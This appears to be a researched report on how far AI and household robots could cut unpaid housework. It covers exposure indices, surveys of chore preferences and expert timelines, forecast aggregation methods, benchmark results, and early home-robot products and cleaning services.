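A newer method scores jobs by what people ask AI to do. Broady and colleagues describe a 2025 index by Tomlinson and colleagues, who analysed 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot. Its "AI applicability score" combines how much of a job's work shows up in the conversations, how often Copilot completes it, and how much of the activity Copilot can help with. Customer service representatives score 0.44 and maids score 0.01. Copilot's completion rate for maids' work is 0.94, but their score is low because hardly any of that work comes up in the conversations, which is unsurprising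 since Copilot can't do physical tasks.

Maids score 0.69 in Frey and Osborne's study and 0.01 on the Copilot index. The scores don't conflict, because Frey and Osborne's covers any computer-controlled equipment and the Copilot index covers only a chatbot. The low Copilot score therefore shouldn't count as evidence that robots won't soon clean houses.

Exposure scores roughly predict where workers save time. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds larger savings in more exposed occupations and the smallest in manual and service jobs. But the savings are small. Users in professional jobs report working about 2.8% less time, and those in administrative jobs 1.9% less. Multiplying diary minutes by exposure scores would therefore be a mistake, because a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that people will save 40% of their time.

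The economist Gad Levanon makes a different objection, that exposure rankings can give a records clerk and an operations manager the same score although machines are much more likely to replace the clerk. The same problem would arise at home, where a chatbot may help a parent choose a birthday present but the parent still has to make the choice.

No published index seems to score the activities in time diaries themselves, but American figures for 2025 allow a crude estimate. People averaged 0.69 hours a day on purchasing and 0.14 on household and personal planning. If a language model halved both, it would save 25 minutes a day, or about an eighth of all unpaid work. This estimate is probably too high because purchasing includes walking around shops, although it also leaves out help with children's homework. Saving 50–60% of unpaid work time would require machines that do physical work.

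The closest attempt, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), measures web browsing, using records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. The researchers had a language model judge how much each website overlapped with what a chatbot can do, then scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, went to overlapping sites. Households that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024.

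Blank and colleagues then used the score to estimate the effects of adopting ChatGPT. Leisure browsing rose, while time on "productive" sites, including ChatGPT, stayed the same. From a model of how households divide their time, they infer that productive online tasks became 76–176% more efficient. This result is hard to apply to unpaid work because their productive tasks include education and job hunting, which fail the third-party criterion, and because the data leave out phones and everything people do offline. The estimated rise in leisure browsing, about 4.5-fold, also seems too large to take at face value.

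### Which chores people want to automate

Neither the borrowed scores nor the panel's estimates account for whether households want to use the technology. Nihon University's simulations correct for this by multiplying the panel's estimates by the share of people who would consider using it. The researchers calculated this share separately for each task and for each country, sex and age group, but they assume that willing and unwilling people within a group spend the same amount of time on the task.

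Respondents first answered whether they would "consider using" the technology if it existed. Those who said yes then saw a price and said whether they would still use it, which is a much better test. But the price was the lowest any expert had estimated, so even these answers could be too optimistic. Respondents also had to imagine the machine, and one may have pictured a silent robot that cooks very well while another pictured a noisy arm bolted to the worktop.

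In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,949 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs, to find out which chores people most want to hand over. Each person rated 50 of about 2,000 tasks from 1 to 10 for how much they wanted a robot to do them. The researchers grouped the tasks into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, then compared the ranking with how long people spend on each activity and how they say they feel while doing it.

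How much people wanted robots to do an activity was almost unrelated to how much time the activity takes (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.03). People were keener to automate activities that made them less happy (a correlation of −0.36) and those that caused more pain (0.30). The result for pain is less certain because the study tested six feelings and the correlation with pain only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

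Americans spend more time preparing food and drink than on any other household activity, but it came last in the ranking of what they want a robot to do. Cleaning up the kitchen ranked high. A forecast that multiplies the minutes spent on each task by the feasibility of automating it will therefore show the largest savings in cooking, where households may be least interested. Automating cleaning could save less time, but more people might buy a machine that does it.

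Only 2% of the survey's respondents had high incomes, although richer people will probably buy the first expensive robots. One group reported how they felt about the tasks and another reported which tasks they wanted robots to do, so the study can't show that someone who hates ironing wants a robot to do it. Respondents could also rate a robot 9 out of 10 without having to buy it. Their wishes can change once a machine exists, since someone who enjoys cooking on Sunday may still want a robot to make dinner on Tuesday.

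## When AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry

Folding laundry is one of the few chores whose automation AI researchers have forecast several times in answer to the same question. In 2016 they gave machines a 50% chance of matching a shop assistant at folding laundry by about the start of 2022. Researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates. These forecasts are a useful record of how experts judge one physical chore, but the dates depend heavily on how the question is asked and how the answers are combined.

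### One chore in three surveys

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They ran the survey in May and June 2016, and 352 people replied. Each of the survey's 32 milestones went to a random subset of respondents. Thirty people got the milestone "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee."

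Respondents estimated when this would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the "best resourced labs" could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would decide to try, so the milestone could be met without anyone building the robot or selling it to households.

The combined forecast put the chance of robots folding laundry at 50% after 5.6 years, or around the start of 2022. Respondents expected laundry folding to come before simple Python programs (8.2 years) and good high-school history essays (9.6 years), both of which AI models were writing by 2023.

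The research project AI Impacts repeated most of the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which drew 738 responses. A third survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and about 250 answers per task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of both. In 2023, the combined forecast gave laundry folding at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. The paper charts the year in which each survey's forecast reached 50% but doesn't print those years. Among people who answered one form of the question, the typical time to a 50% chance changed by only about 0.7 years between the surveys, with a margin of error of roughly four years either way.

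Probably few of these respondents specialized in robot hands. The 2016 paper acknowledges that its sample represents machine learning rather than all of AI, and compares it with a 2017 survey that included roboticists. The median date for human-level AI was 2065 among the roboticists and 2057 among the machine learning researchers. An eight-year gap is small for such a distant event, but the gap could be proportionally larger for a task that depends on handling cloth.

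### How three answers become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit each person's answers with a smooth curve that starts at zero on the survey date and rises towards 100%. They then average the curves, and the 50% year is the year when the average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers put the chance that a laundry-folding robot will be feasible by 2030 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2030 becomes the group's 50% year, although two of the three think the robot probably won't be feasible by then. The median would instead give a probability of 40% for 2030 and a later 50% year.

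The way researchers combine the answers can move a date by years. In the 2016 survey, respondents forecast when AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games. Averaging their curves gives a 50% chance after 8.8 years, in early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) combined the same answers by taking the median of the numbers that define each curve, and got late 2033. An AI system reached the milestone in March 2020, about five years before the first date and more than thirteen before the second.

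The curves also don't always match people's answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this type of curve can't always pass through three points. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. In this case, though, more flexible curves barely change the combined result.

### How the question shifts the answer

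In all three surveys, half of the respondents were asked how many years it would take until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half were asked how likely it was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with consistent beliefs should give the same forecast either way.

Researchers gave different forecasts depending on how the surveys asked the question. The clearest example is human-level AI, which the surveys define as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, asking how many years it would take to reach a given probability produced a 50% chance after 17 years, while asking for the probability after a given number of years produced a 50% chance after 34. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curves fitted to them didn't create it. According to Adamczewski, the median person asked for the 50% date said 20 years, while the median person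 asked about 40 years from now gave a probability of 50%.

Another change of wording had an even larger effect. Some respondents forecast when machines could do all *occupations*, rather than all *tasks*, better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the 50% dates from different parts of the 2023 survey and from different ways of combining them.

| Question and method | 50% date |
|---|---|
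| All tasks, people name the year | 2040 |
| All tasks, people name the probability | 2057 |
| All tasks, both forms averaged | 2047 |
| All occupations, both forms averaged | 2116 |
| Tasks and occupations together, using the median | 2073 |

Nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts, and the survey teams give them equal weight. The gap may exist because the years named in the question act as a hint. A person asked about 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that 50 years is a normal amount of time for something difficult.

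The same effect probably influenced the laundry date. If answers to the two forms differed by a factor of two in 2016, the combined answer of 5.6 years could have come from about 4 years in one group and 8 in the other, with only about 15 people in each. The 50% date would then have been 2020 or 2024, depending on the form.

The difference between tasks and occupations may matter especially for housework. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may think of physical work when considering occupations but not tasks. If this is right, the often quoted date of 2047 could come partly from people who were picturing a computer, and it would be a poor guide to when a machine could clean a bathroom.

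Small changes to a milestone can also make trends misleading. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers, describing the laundry task in the same words as the 2016 survey but asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public". Publication is easier to check than feasibility, and it should happen later, because a lab has to decide to do the work and then publish it. Respondents were also more optimistic than in 2016 about a robot that can assemble any LEGO set, but the 2019 wording made the task easier by allowing specialized hardware, which the 2016 wording had ruled out.

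### Why most of the dates moved later

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 of the milestones with those in the later surveys and found that 15 had moved later and 3 earlier. Part of this shift follows from the method, so it is weaker evidence that researchers were too optimistic in 2016 than it looks.

A curve that starts on the date of the survey can't reach 50% before that date. The 2016 respondents expected laundry folding around the start of 2022. The next survey opened in June 2022, so its laundry date had to be later, whatever its respondents thought. The same applies to poker and the video game Angry Birds, which the 2016 group expected by early 2020. According to Zhang and colleagues, an AI system had already beaten top human players at poker in 2019. The later surveys still included poker because their organizers kept all the old tasks, whether or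 not they thought AI had achieved them.

Zhang and colleagues offer a better test of the 2016 forecasts. By adding up the respondents' probabilities, they found that the group expected AI to reach about 4 milestones by January 2022, with a margin of error from 1 to 7. AI had reached 2, which is slightly fewer than expected but too close to show a general bias. Both were games, and AI reached them before the dates by which the group gave them a 50% chance.

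Events given a 50% chance of happening by a certain date should also miss that date about half the time. One late robot can't show that the 2016 group's forecast was unreasonable, just as one flip of tails can't show that a coin is biased.

### Whether robots have met the standard

The laundry milestone leaves out much of what a judge would need to know, including what counts as laundry. A clothing store employee mostly folds clean new garments, many of them the same shape, on a clear table. A family's basket has odd socks, a fitted sheet and a child's inside-out jumper. A robot could fold T-shirts as well as the employee and still be unable to fold half of the family's basket.

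The wording doesn't specify the type of machine either. The LEGO milestone rules out specialized hardware, but the laundry milestone doesn't, so a large machine that only folds shirts could arguably count. It might suit a commercial laundry but would be of little use in a small flat.

The laundry milestone also doesn't rule out human help, whereas several milestones the researchers added in 2023, such as wiring a new house, require the machine to work "without more input from humans". It would be strange to count a teleoperated robot, since a person would be doing much of the folding, but a judge would still have to decide whether to count a robot that calls for help with one shirt in fifty.

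In a convincing test, a robot and several store employees would fold the same mixed basket of clothes. The testers would choose garments the robot's engineers had never seen, and judges would rate the folded piles without knowing who folded them. The results would include every failed attempt and every minute of human help.

Around 2020, the towel-folding robots described earlier were still slower than a person, even though towels are among the easiest things to fold. The forecast of early 2022 therefore looks too early, unless a very well-funded lab could have closed the gap within a year. This exception makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because a robot that fails the test shows only that one lab hasn't succeeded yet.

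These older results can't show whether robots had reached the standard by December 2026, and neither can the surveys, which only collected opinions. Without a side-by-side test on mixed garments, calling the milestone met or missed would be a guess.

The milestone's speed requirement is also stricter than it needs to be for unpaid work. Suppose a person folds 100 items at 30 seconds each, which takes 50 minutes. A robot needs 40 seconds per item and fails on 5 of them, and a person spends a minute fixing each failure. The robot takes about 67 minutes, so it is too slow to meet the milestone. But the household spends only 5 minutes on folding instead of 50, plus the time it takes to load the robot. A slow robot can work while everyone is asleep, if it is quiet and doesn't need watching.

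In other respects the milestone is too easy, because it leaves out collecting and sorting the clothes and putting them away in the right drawers. This may be why the 65-expert panel was cautious about the same chore. Its ten-year estimate of 44% for ironing and folding is a share of the work, so it doesn't contradict a forecast that a robot will probably fold as well as a shop assistant by then.

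### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the survey aims to track what each group believes about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. This improves on surveys held years apart because the institute can see whether the same people change their minds.

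However, the panel's best-known forecast has little to do with housework. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when panellists expect most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition of artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical tasks in "primarily non-physical" occupations, so an AI system could meet it without being able to handle objects. The median expert saw an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

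An earlier round of the panel covered robotics, and its results would be more relevant to chores than the general forecast. The institute has no obvious financial interest in optimistic answers. Some of its experts might have one, since they include industry leaders, but the superforecasters' median year was 2047, very close to the experts' 2050.

The choice of scenarios could still bias the answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the "slow progress" scenario the panel used. It cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expects a general-purpose humanoid for household chores around 2035. The post argues that even Jonas seems less optimistic than the slow scenario. If so, panellists who expected robots to arrive late may have had no option that matched their view.

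### Prices and sales on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which the site combines and later scores. One of its questions, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…*, is whether such a robot will cost under $20,000 and be able to learn new tasks from video. By July 2026 the combined forecast from 112 people was 74%, up from 45% in October 2025.

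This forecast is about price and learning, so a robot could satisfy it and still be bad at chores. For example, it might learn to fold a shirt from a video but fold slowly or drop every tenth shirt. The price condition may not be very demanding, since one reason users listed is that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000. Learning from video is probably harder.

Another question, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), comes much closer to measuring adoption. It covers humanoids bought for domestic tasks before 2031. The estimate in October 2025 was 3.47 million, from only 23 forecasters. If each of those robots went to a different American home, fewer than 3% of American households would have one. Spread across the world, they would have almost no effect on average hours of housework, even if they folded laundry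 well.

The two forecasts are compatible, since a cheap robot could well be on sale by 2030 while hardly anyone has one at home. Forecasters on the site usually compete to be accurate and have less reason than a manufacturer to exaggerate, but people who choose to answer questions about robots may be unusually enthusiastic about them.

### Bank of America's 3 billion humanoids

Bank of America has made the largest of these forecasts, projecting 3 billion humanoid robots by 2060, with 62% of them in homes. That would be about 1.9 billion household robots, or roughly one for every five people if the world's population is then around 10 billion.

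The projection estimates the number of machines but not how much housework they would do. The bank also has a financial interest in the subject, because banks earn fees when companies raise money and when clients trade shares, and a forecast of a vast new industry encourages both. That doesn't make the projection wrong, but it is a reason to check its assumptions.

If the Metaculus estimate of about 3.5 million domestic humanoids at the end of 2030 is right, the number in homes would have to grow by about 23% a year for the following 30 years. That is fast, but not absurd for a product that starts from a small base. The growth would have to continue long after enthusiasts had bought their robots, when most of the remaining buyers would be families with less money or less interest.

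The forecasts can also be checked against robot production. If a robot lasts ten years, keeping 3 billion in use takes 300 million new ones a year. This is about 16 times the 18.6 million household service robots sold worldwide in 2019, most of which were far simpler machines. Denain and Rivière (2026) examine robot production more generally in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, looking at factory construction times, component supply and the record of similar products. They expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a human worker at a fraction of the cost, but note that robots are physical objects and can't be copied like software.

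Production figures can also mislead forecasters about how quickly robots are taking over work. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that humanoid production, mostly in China, rose tenfold in 2025, while real-world use rose by just 10%. Interact Analysis sells market research on the industry, so it might be expected to stress growth, which makes its caution about use more credible.

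## Home robots in 2025 and 2026: test results and paid services

By late 2026, tests and the first paid services gave better evidence than production counts of how much housework a robot can do. The American company Figure tested its humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco, where it completed 56% of its attempts at three chores (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). Some residents of the city can also hire humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour, but a person steers each robot from another building, so the service is weak evidence of what the robots can do alone.

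### How a household robot works

Most new household robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on a huge number of images and texts, so it can tell a mug from a bowl. They then train it on recordings of chores.

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model. The model receives images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, the positions of the robot's joints, and a code for the chore. It estimates which stage of the chore the robot has reached, such as opening the fridge, and then produces 30 commands at once, enough for about a second of movement. It generates these commands by starting from random numbers and adjusting them until they resemble the movements in its training recordings. Then it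 takes in new images and repeats the process.

Figure's robots divide this work between two networks. According to Figure's *Helix*, a slower one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster one sends 200 commands a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version in which the faster network also uses palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors, and it controls the whole body, including individual fingers.

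Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a chore while a computer stores the camera images and the person's commands. The model learns to give similar commands when it receives similar images. Teleoperation takes a lot of labour, so researchers also look for data that takes less work to collect. *RDT2*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, used over 10,000 hours of demonstrations collected with a portable hand-held device. Figure collects recordings of people's everyday activity, and Fox reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week. They add about 35 minutes of material every second.

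A serious weakness of demonstrations is that nearly all of them go well. A robot may train on hundreds of examples of someone picking up a cup and hardly any of someone missing the cup and trying again. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many of their robot's attempts. When they added examples of recovering from mistakes, the success rate of a model specialized in turning on a radio rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But preparing such examples took too long to repeat for 100 chores.

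### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The broadest test of household robots is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition at Stanford University in which a simulated robot with wheels and two arms does whole chores, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The first year's 50 chores took 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest took about 14, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) doubled the number of chores to 100 and gave teams 200 demonstrations of each chore, 20,000 in total, by people steering the robot.

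A chore counts as finished only if the robot meets every condition of the goal. A robot that puts away three of four plates fails but gets 0.75 in partial credit. In 2026, robots also had to finish within 1.5 times the average length of the human demonstrations. People gave those demonstrations by steering a robot and would probably have been much faster by hand, so a robot can pass this test and still be slow compared with a person doing the chore.

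| Entry | Chores | Runs finished | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 (9th place) | 100 | 27.3% | 0.446 |
| A²-WLA, single model, 2026 | 100 | 27.2% | 0.460 |
| A²-MEAS, complete system, 2026 | 100 | 45.4% | 0.641 |

The 2025 figures come from Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, and those for the two A² systems come from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The rise from 12.4% to 45.4% reflects both better robots and different chores, since half of the chores in 2026 were new. The 2025 results also come from hidden test cases, while the 2026 results come from public ones. The 2025 winner, which came ninth in 2026, provides a cleaner comparison. On the 50 chores that appeared in both years, its learned model's partial-credit score rose from 0.260 to 0.371, even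 though the time limit was a quarter shorter.

The A²-MEAS system finished at least one of its ten runs on 88 of the chores, but averaged 0.8 or more in partial credit on only 34. It can therefore do many chores only some of the time. The expert panel's question about how much of a task "can be automated" didn't specify how often a machine has to succeed, and for chores like these the answer depends almost entirely on the success rate required.

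Larchenko and colleagues also let a general-purpose AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, control the robot on 14 chores where their own model was weak. Before the test, Astra practised each chore in simulated rooms that the test did not use. It listed the hard parts and tried them one at a time, returning to a saved scene after each failure. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with the human demonstrations. It also wrote down what worked. During the test, it relied on these notes and wrote short programs that moved the gripper to a chosen spot.

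Astra's average partial-credit score on the 14 chores was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned model. The researchers had picked these chores partly because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gain would probably be smaller on other chores. A typical run took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the events in the simulation, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation stopped while Astra was computing, so food didn't keep cooking during the delays as it would in a real kitchen.

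People steering the same simulated robot could do all 100 chores, which suggests its software limits it more than its arms do. However, simulators still poorly model how robots grasp real objects, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The robots had also trained on 200 examples of every chore in the test. A 45% score therefore doesn't mean a robot could do 45% of the housework in someone's home.

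### Trials in unfamiliar homes

A robot that works only in the homes where it trained would make a poor product, because somebody would have to record new demonstrations for every buyer. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested how much its π0.5 model depends on data from many places. The full model succeeded in 83% of tests that resembled its training data, while a version trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes succeeded in 57%. In less familiar tests, leaving out those recordings cut the share of instructions the robot followed from 94% to 33%.

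In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 was trained on data from around 104 homes. In new homes it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves, but it often failed on the first try. Rivière and Denain judged laundry folding and bedroom tidying to be the household tasks closest to real use, partly because Physical Intelligence had demonstrated both in unfamiliar homes.

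Figure's test of its Helix 2.5 model in September 2026 is larger and has stricter rules. The company rented the 30 homes and published about four hours of video, according to Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the results, describes three chores that the robot attempted 140 times each: putting 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, folding four towels and putting them in a basket, and making a bed with two pillows and a duvet. Figure gave no partial credit and counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

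The robot made the bed in 67% of attempts, folded all the towels in 62% and put away all the toys in 40%. An otherwise identical model trained without the recordings of human activity succeeded in 8% of attempts overall. This may be the most important result for forecasters, because recordings of people are much easier to collect than recordings of robots. If success keeps rising with the amount of data, home robots could improve faster than they did when someone had to steer a robot through every example.

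The homes were unfamiliar to the robot, but it had already learned the three chores in other places, with a separately trained version of the model for each one. Figure brought its own toys, towels and bedding, although it made sure that none had appeared in the training data for the chores. A rented home is probably also emptier than one where a family lives. The 420 attempts took place in only 30 homes, and attempts in the same home shared the same furniture and lighting, so the true success rate is less certain than it would be after 420 independent tests.

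Still, the result is a large advance over a model that needs data from each home. Helix 2.5 matched the success rate its predecessor had achieved at a single known site, while using half as much data on the chores, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home. Tests in thirty homes in one region don't meet that standard, but they show that such robots can work outside film sets.

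Robots' speed varies a lot between chores. In Figure's videos, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but took over five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Rivière and Denain estimate that Figure's robots are about five times slower than a person at folding towels, and that household robots in general are two to ten times slower than people. This matters little if a robot makes few enough mistakes to work unattended.

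### Why long jobs fail

The earlier table-clearing example, in which small errors added up over 20 pick-ups, follows a general formula. If the steps of a chore succeed or fail independently:

*chance of finishing the job = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)*

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time finishes about 61% of 50-step jobs (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 98% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Fifty steps is realistic. In one company video, two robots reset a bedroom in under two minutes, according to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*. Gadget Review's *Two Humanoid Robots Clean a Bedroom* counts 61 separate actions in that video. At 99% per action, the robots would complete the routine without a mistake only 54% of the time.

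The same formula, run backwards, gives a rough estimate of how well Helix 2.5 handled each item.

| Chore | Items or parts | Whole job finished | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away toys | 13–15 | 40% | About 94% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 67% | About 91% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 62% | About 89% |

Tidying toys has the lowest success rate for the whole job but the highest for a single item. The robot seems to have been better at picking up a toy than at folding a towel, but it failed the whole job more often because it had to pick up 14 toys. A robot that leaves one toy on the floor has still done most of the work, so a success rate for whole jobs understates the time it saves. But a robot that puts away 20 glasses and breaks one may create more work than it saves.

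Engineers can also improve the odds by teaching robots to notice their mistakes. In the 50-step example, suppose the robot detects half of its errors and retries those steps once, with the same 99% chance of success. It then finishes about 78% of jobs instead of 61%. If it detects every error, it finishes over 99%. The shortage of recoveries in the training data therefore matters a lot. According to 智东西, the robot in one of Figure's videos missed the last object, changed its angle and tried again.

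Remote help is another way to deal with the remaining errors. If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, it makes half an error on average in a 50-step job, which is too unreliable to leave it completely alone. But if an operator can fix each error in two minutes, the job takes only about one minute of human time on average. One operator could then look after many robots, provided that the robots signal when they need help and don't all need it at once.

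Home services could therefore become much cheaper well before robots are fully autonomous. The key measure is how much operator time each hour of robot work requires, which ranges from 60 minutes under constant human control to zero under full autonomy. Companies rarely announce this number, although it is more informative than whether the robot "uses AI".

### NEO, a robot for sale

In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). The robot can unload a dishwasher and water plants, and its battery lasts four hours. For harder jobs, such as vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee with a virtual reality headset can control the robot and see through its cameras.

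A Wall Street Journal reporter ran the most useful outside test of NEO, and the robot did none of its tasks autonomously. That test is more than a year old, and 1X may have improved the software since. But in February 2026, Rivière and Denain wrote that a demonstration of NEO watering plants didn't look autonomous to them.

Orders indicate interest in a robot but not how many homes use one, and there seem to be no reliable figures on how many NEOs 1X has delivered. Renting a NEO costs about $6,000 a year. If the robot needs an employee's help with most chores, the household is in effect paying for a remote cleaner who works through an expensive machine.

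### Two cleaning services in San Francisco

Gatsby, a San Francisco company, launched a humanoid cleaning service on 14 May 2026 at $150 per apartment, regardless of size. It uses robots made by other companies, according to Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*. Gatsby says the service runs with no live human operator, PYMNTS reports. The company also says its price is close to what human cleaners charge in the city.

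If the claim about autonomy is true, Gatsby is well ahead of the published tests. A robot that finished chores only as often as Figure's did would leave four or five out of ten undone, and few people would pay $150 for that. Gatsby might choose easier chores, or send an employee to set up the robot and finish the job, and still truthfully report that nobody was steering it remotely. Until someone outside the company times a visit and counts the interventions, the claim is too uncertain to use in a forecast. There is also no reliable count of the homes Gatsby has cleaned.

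Tau Robotics, which began sending robots into homes in late July 2026, is much more open about human control. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that the robots vacuum, tidy, wipe surfaces, scrub and empty the trash. An operator watches each robot's cameras and controls it for the whole visit, while software helps with balance and movement. PYMNTS reports that every operator works from the company's building in the city. By the measure above, the service uses at least 60 minutes of human time for each hour of robot work.

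The service was still small at the end of the year. In August the company had eight humanoids, used most of them for development, and limited visits to an hour. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reported on 3 December that only selected applicants could book. Tau now usually sends two robots to each home, each with its own operator. If the $30 covers both robots, it leaves $15 an hour per operator, less than San Francisco's minimum wage. The price is therefore probably a poor guide to what the service costs to run.

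Tau may be willing to lose money on visits because they also provide training data. It records every visit and uses the video, including people's unblurred faces, to train models that it hopes will one day clean without an operator. Customers can't opt out of the recording, but they can ask Tau to delete the video afterwards and can keep the robot out of particular rooms. The robot stays out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless customers ask for those to be cleaned. The visits serve the same purpose as the teleoperated demonstrations researchers collect in laboratories, but take place in real homes.

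Independent experts have doubts about both services. Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked in the field for 40 years, told a local television station, "I really think it is too early," according to PYMNTS. He thinks even picking things up off the floor is still a challenge for robots. Figure's robot cleared the floor of toys in only 40% of attempts, which partly supports his view but also shows that a robot can now do the task some of the time.

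Tau may also struggle to get more robots. Its robots are made by Unitree, a Chinese company, and the US government barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids because of security flaws in the week of the launch. Robots already in the country can stay in use.

### Trials and rentals in China

In Shenzhen, the Chinese company X Square pairs a robot with a human cleaner, so the state of the flat afterwards doesn't show how much the robot contributed. A useful test would compare how long the cleaner takes with and without the robot in similar homes. If the cleaner needs two hours alone and an hour and a half with the robot, the robot saves a quarter of the cleaner's time, however many chores it appears to do. The time with the robot should include any spent fixing its mistakes, since half an hour of corrections would cancel that saving.

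A trial in Wuhan could produce better evidence, because the robots would stay with families. Hubei Giga World Robot planned to lend 100 of its humanoids to ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026). The company says the robot can do long chores independently in real homes. In the company's promotional video, it cooks tomatoes and eggs, makes the bed, cleans the toilet, loads the washing machine, hangs out and folds the laundry, and feeds the fish. That is a much wider range of chores than in any of the tests above, but the video doesn't show how many attempts each one took.

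More than 2,000 people sent messages asking to take part, and the company promised to choose different kinds of families, but the volunteers will still be unusually keen on robots. A trial in 100 homes would be enough to detect a large time saving if the company records how often each robot fails, who steps in, and how long the family spends on housework before and during the trial. The company has only promised to collect data for finding faults and improving the product, so it may never publish results that forecasters can use.

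So far, people who rent humanoid robots in China mostly want them for purposes other than housework or care. The manufacturer AGIBOT opened a rental service in December 2025 that charges about $517 a day, including a human operator. PYMNTS reports that the service received more than 5,500 orders in three months, and that customers wanted the robots for company parties, shop promotions and livestreams.

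Some Chinese companies are avoiding chores for now. China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026) reports that Qiyuan Robotics is starting with a companion robot 88 centimetres tall because homes are much less predictable than factories. Households that buy one will count as robot owners but will still have the same amount of cleaning to do.

### Which housework the robots reach

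The table compares the evidence with the expert panel's five-year forecasts, which came due by mid-2026. It uses the panel's task categories, which are similar to those in time diaries. The entries on kitchens, plants and furniture come mainly from Rivière and Denain.

| Task | What robots could do by late 2026 | Panel's five-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaning | Robot vacuums are common; Helix 2.5 made 67% of beds and finished 40% of toy tidying | 34% |
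| Dishwashing | Figure's robot loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, but without small cutlery and only in a familiar kitchen | 33% |
| Cooking | Robots fried meat that a person had prepared and made a sandwich; none made a full range of simple meals | 32% |
| Ironing and folding | Helix 2.5 folded all four towels in 62% of attempts | 31% |
| Gardening | Robot lawnmowers are common; robots that water house plants spill and pour on the leaves | 27% |
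| Household and car maintenance | A robot positioned planks for a shelf while a person did the screwing | 25% |

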